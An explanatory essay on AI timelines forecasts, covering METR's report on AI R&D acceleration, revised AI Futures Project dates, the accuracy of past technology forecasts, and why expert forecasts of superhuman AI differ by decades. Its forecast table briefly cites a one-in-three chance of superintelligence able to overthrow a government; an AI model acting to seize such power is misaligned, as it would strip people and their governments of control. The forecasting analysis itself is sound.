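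In August, three different ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. They were still surprised by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and AI probably responsible for most of the increase.

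In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then discarded the simulated histories that didn't match this estimate. In the remaining ones, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

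This group has revised its forecasts in both directions because of one link, the help AI provides before coding is fully automated. In 2025 they forecast full coding automation three to five years later than in their earlier model, largely because they had come to expect less of this help. In November 2026 they moved their dates earlier again because AI seemed to be helping more than they had expected.

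The evidence for the latest change is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations are also very unsure how to interpret the evidence. METR's range includes progress at only 1.3 times the old rate. If that figure is right and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times the old one, which would have been much less surprising.

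### How good have the forecasts been?

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel found that fewer than half had come true in time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had, compared with less than 50% in every other field.

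Albright's explanation is that computing and communications were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967 and continued to do so. Many items on the list became possible once chips were cheap enough, so a forecaster who expected that trend to continue could get many of them right.

Recent forecasts of AI, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions with results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but still expected too little, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much.

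Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. AI solved one in September 2026. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was also cautious, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

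The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027, which describes AI automating its own development in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. In August Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%. But if their reading of METR's report is right, AI's effect on AI research was five months ahead of the scenario by November.

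These results come from a short and unusual period. AI improved faster than most people expected, which makes dozens of separate forecasts look bad for the same reason. Eighteen months of slower progress would likewise have made cautious forecasters look good. The record is therefore good evidence that people were slow to accept the faster trend after 2024, but weaker evidence about who will be right about the 2030s.

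### Why current forecasts differ by decades

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his AI forecasts much earlier during 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He then recorded *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, one of GATE's developers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave another forecast on the same podcast (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

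| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
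| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecasts vary partly because they use different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research, a much narrower requirement than beating professionals in every office job. Erdil appears twice because one forecast gives the chance of a particular event by an early date, and the other gives the date by which full automation has an even chance of happening.

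The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. If it does, the median date is 2050, and the experts put the chance of arrival before 2065 at 75%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which happens in about 2057 on a straight line between those two dates. The question asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which adds a further delay.

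However, definitions can't explain why Patel's date is 20 years earlier than the panel's. Patel's AI has to equal the best experts, while the panel's only has to beat nine professionals in ten. The panel also limits the AI's cost to five times that of human labour, but its lower standard for ability would, by itself, suggest an earlier date than Patel's.

Much of this difference comes from beliefs about how much AI can speed up AI research. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is already good at, because a company can try many ideas and measure which ones improve a model. Automating the work could then produce many years of progress in one year. A forecaster who thinks experiments or human judgement will limit the pace gets a much later date from the same evidence.

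The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil is a cleaner comparison, since both give a probability of an intelligence explosion by the same date. The gap between their estimates, 20% and over 50%, must therefore mostly reflect how strong they think the feedback is and how soon they think it will take effect.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the feedback into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks METR's report shows the first link to be much stronger than expected. The report also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would hold research back from the start, because research has already roughly doubled in speed without one. A shortage could still appear later, so Davidson now considers early automation much more likely than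 before, but an explosion afterwards only moderately more likely.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much forecasts depend on that last step. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, whereas in Cotra's earlier Bio Anchors forecast AGI was decades away.

Timing explains some of the rest. The panel answered in April and May, before the main results in mathematics and before METR's report. Patel says that earlier in 2026 the answer would have been "at least the better part of a decade". But new evidence won't make all the forecasts agree, because each expert is also unsure. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

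Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and Christiano's forecast has a similar condition. These forecasters all want companies to slow down. If governments or companies did slow AI down, the milestones could arrive years later than forecast, even if the forecasters had judged every link correctly.
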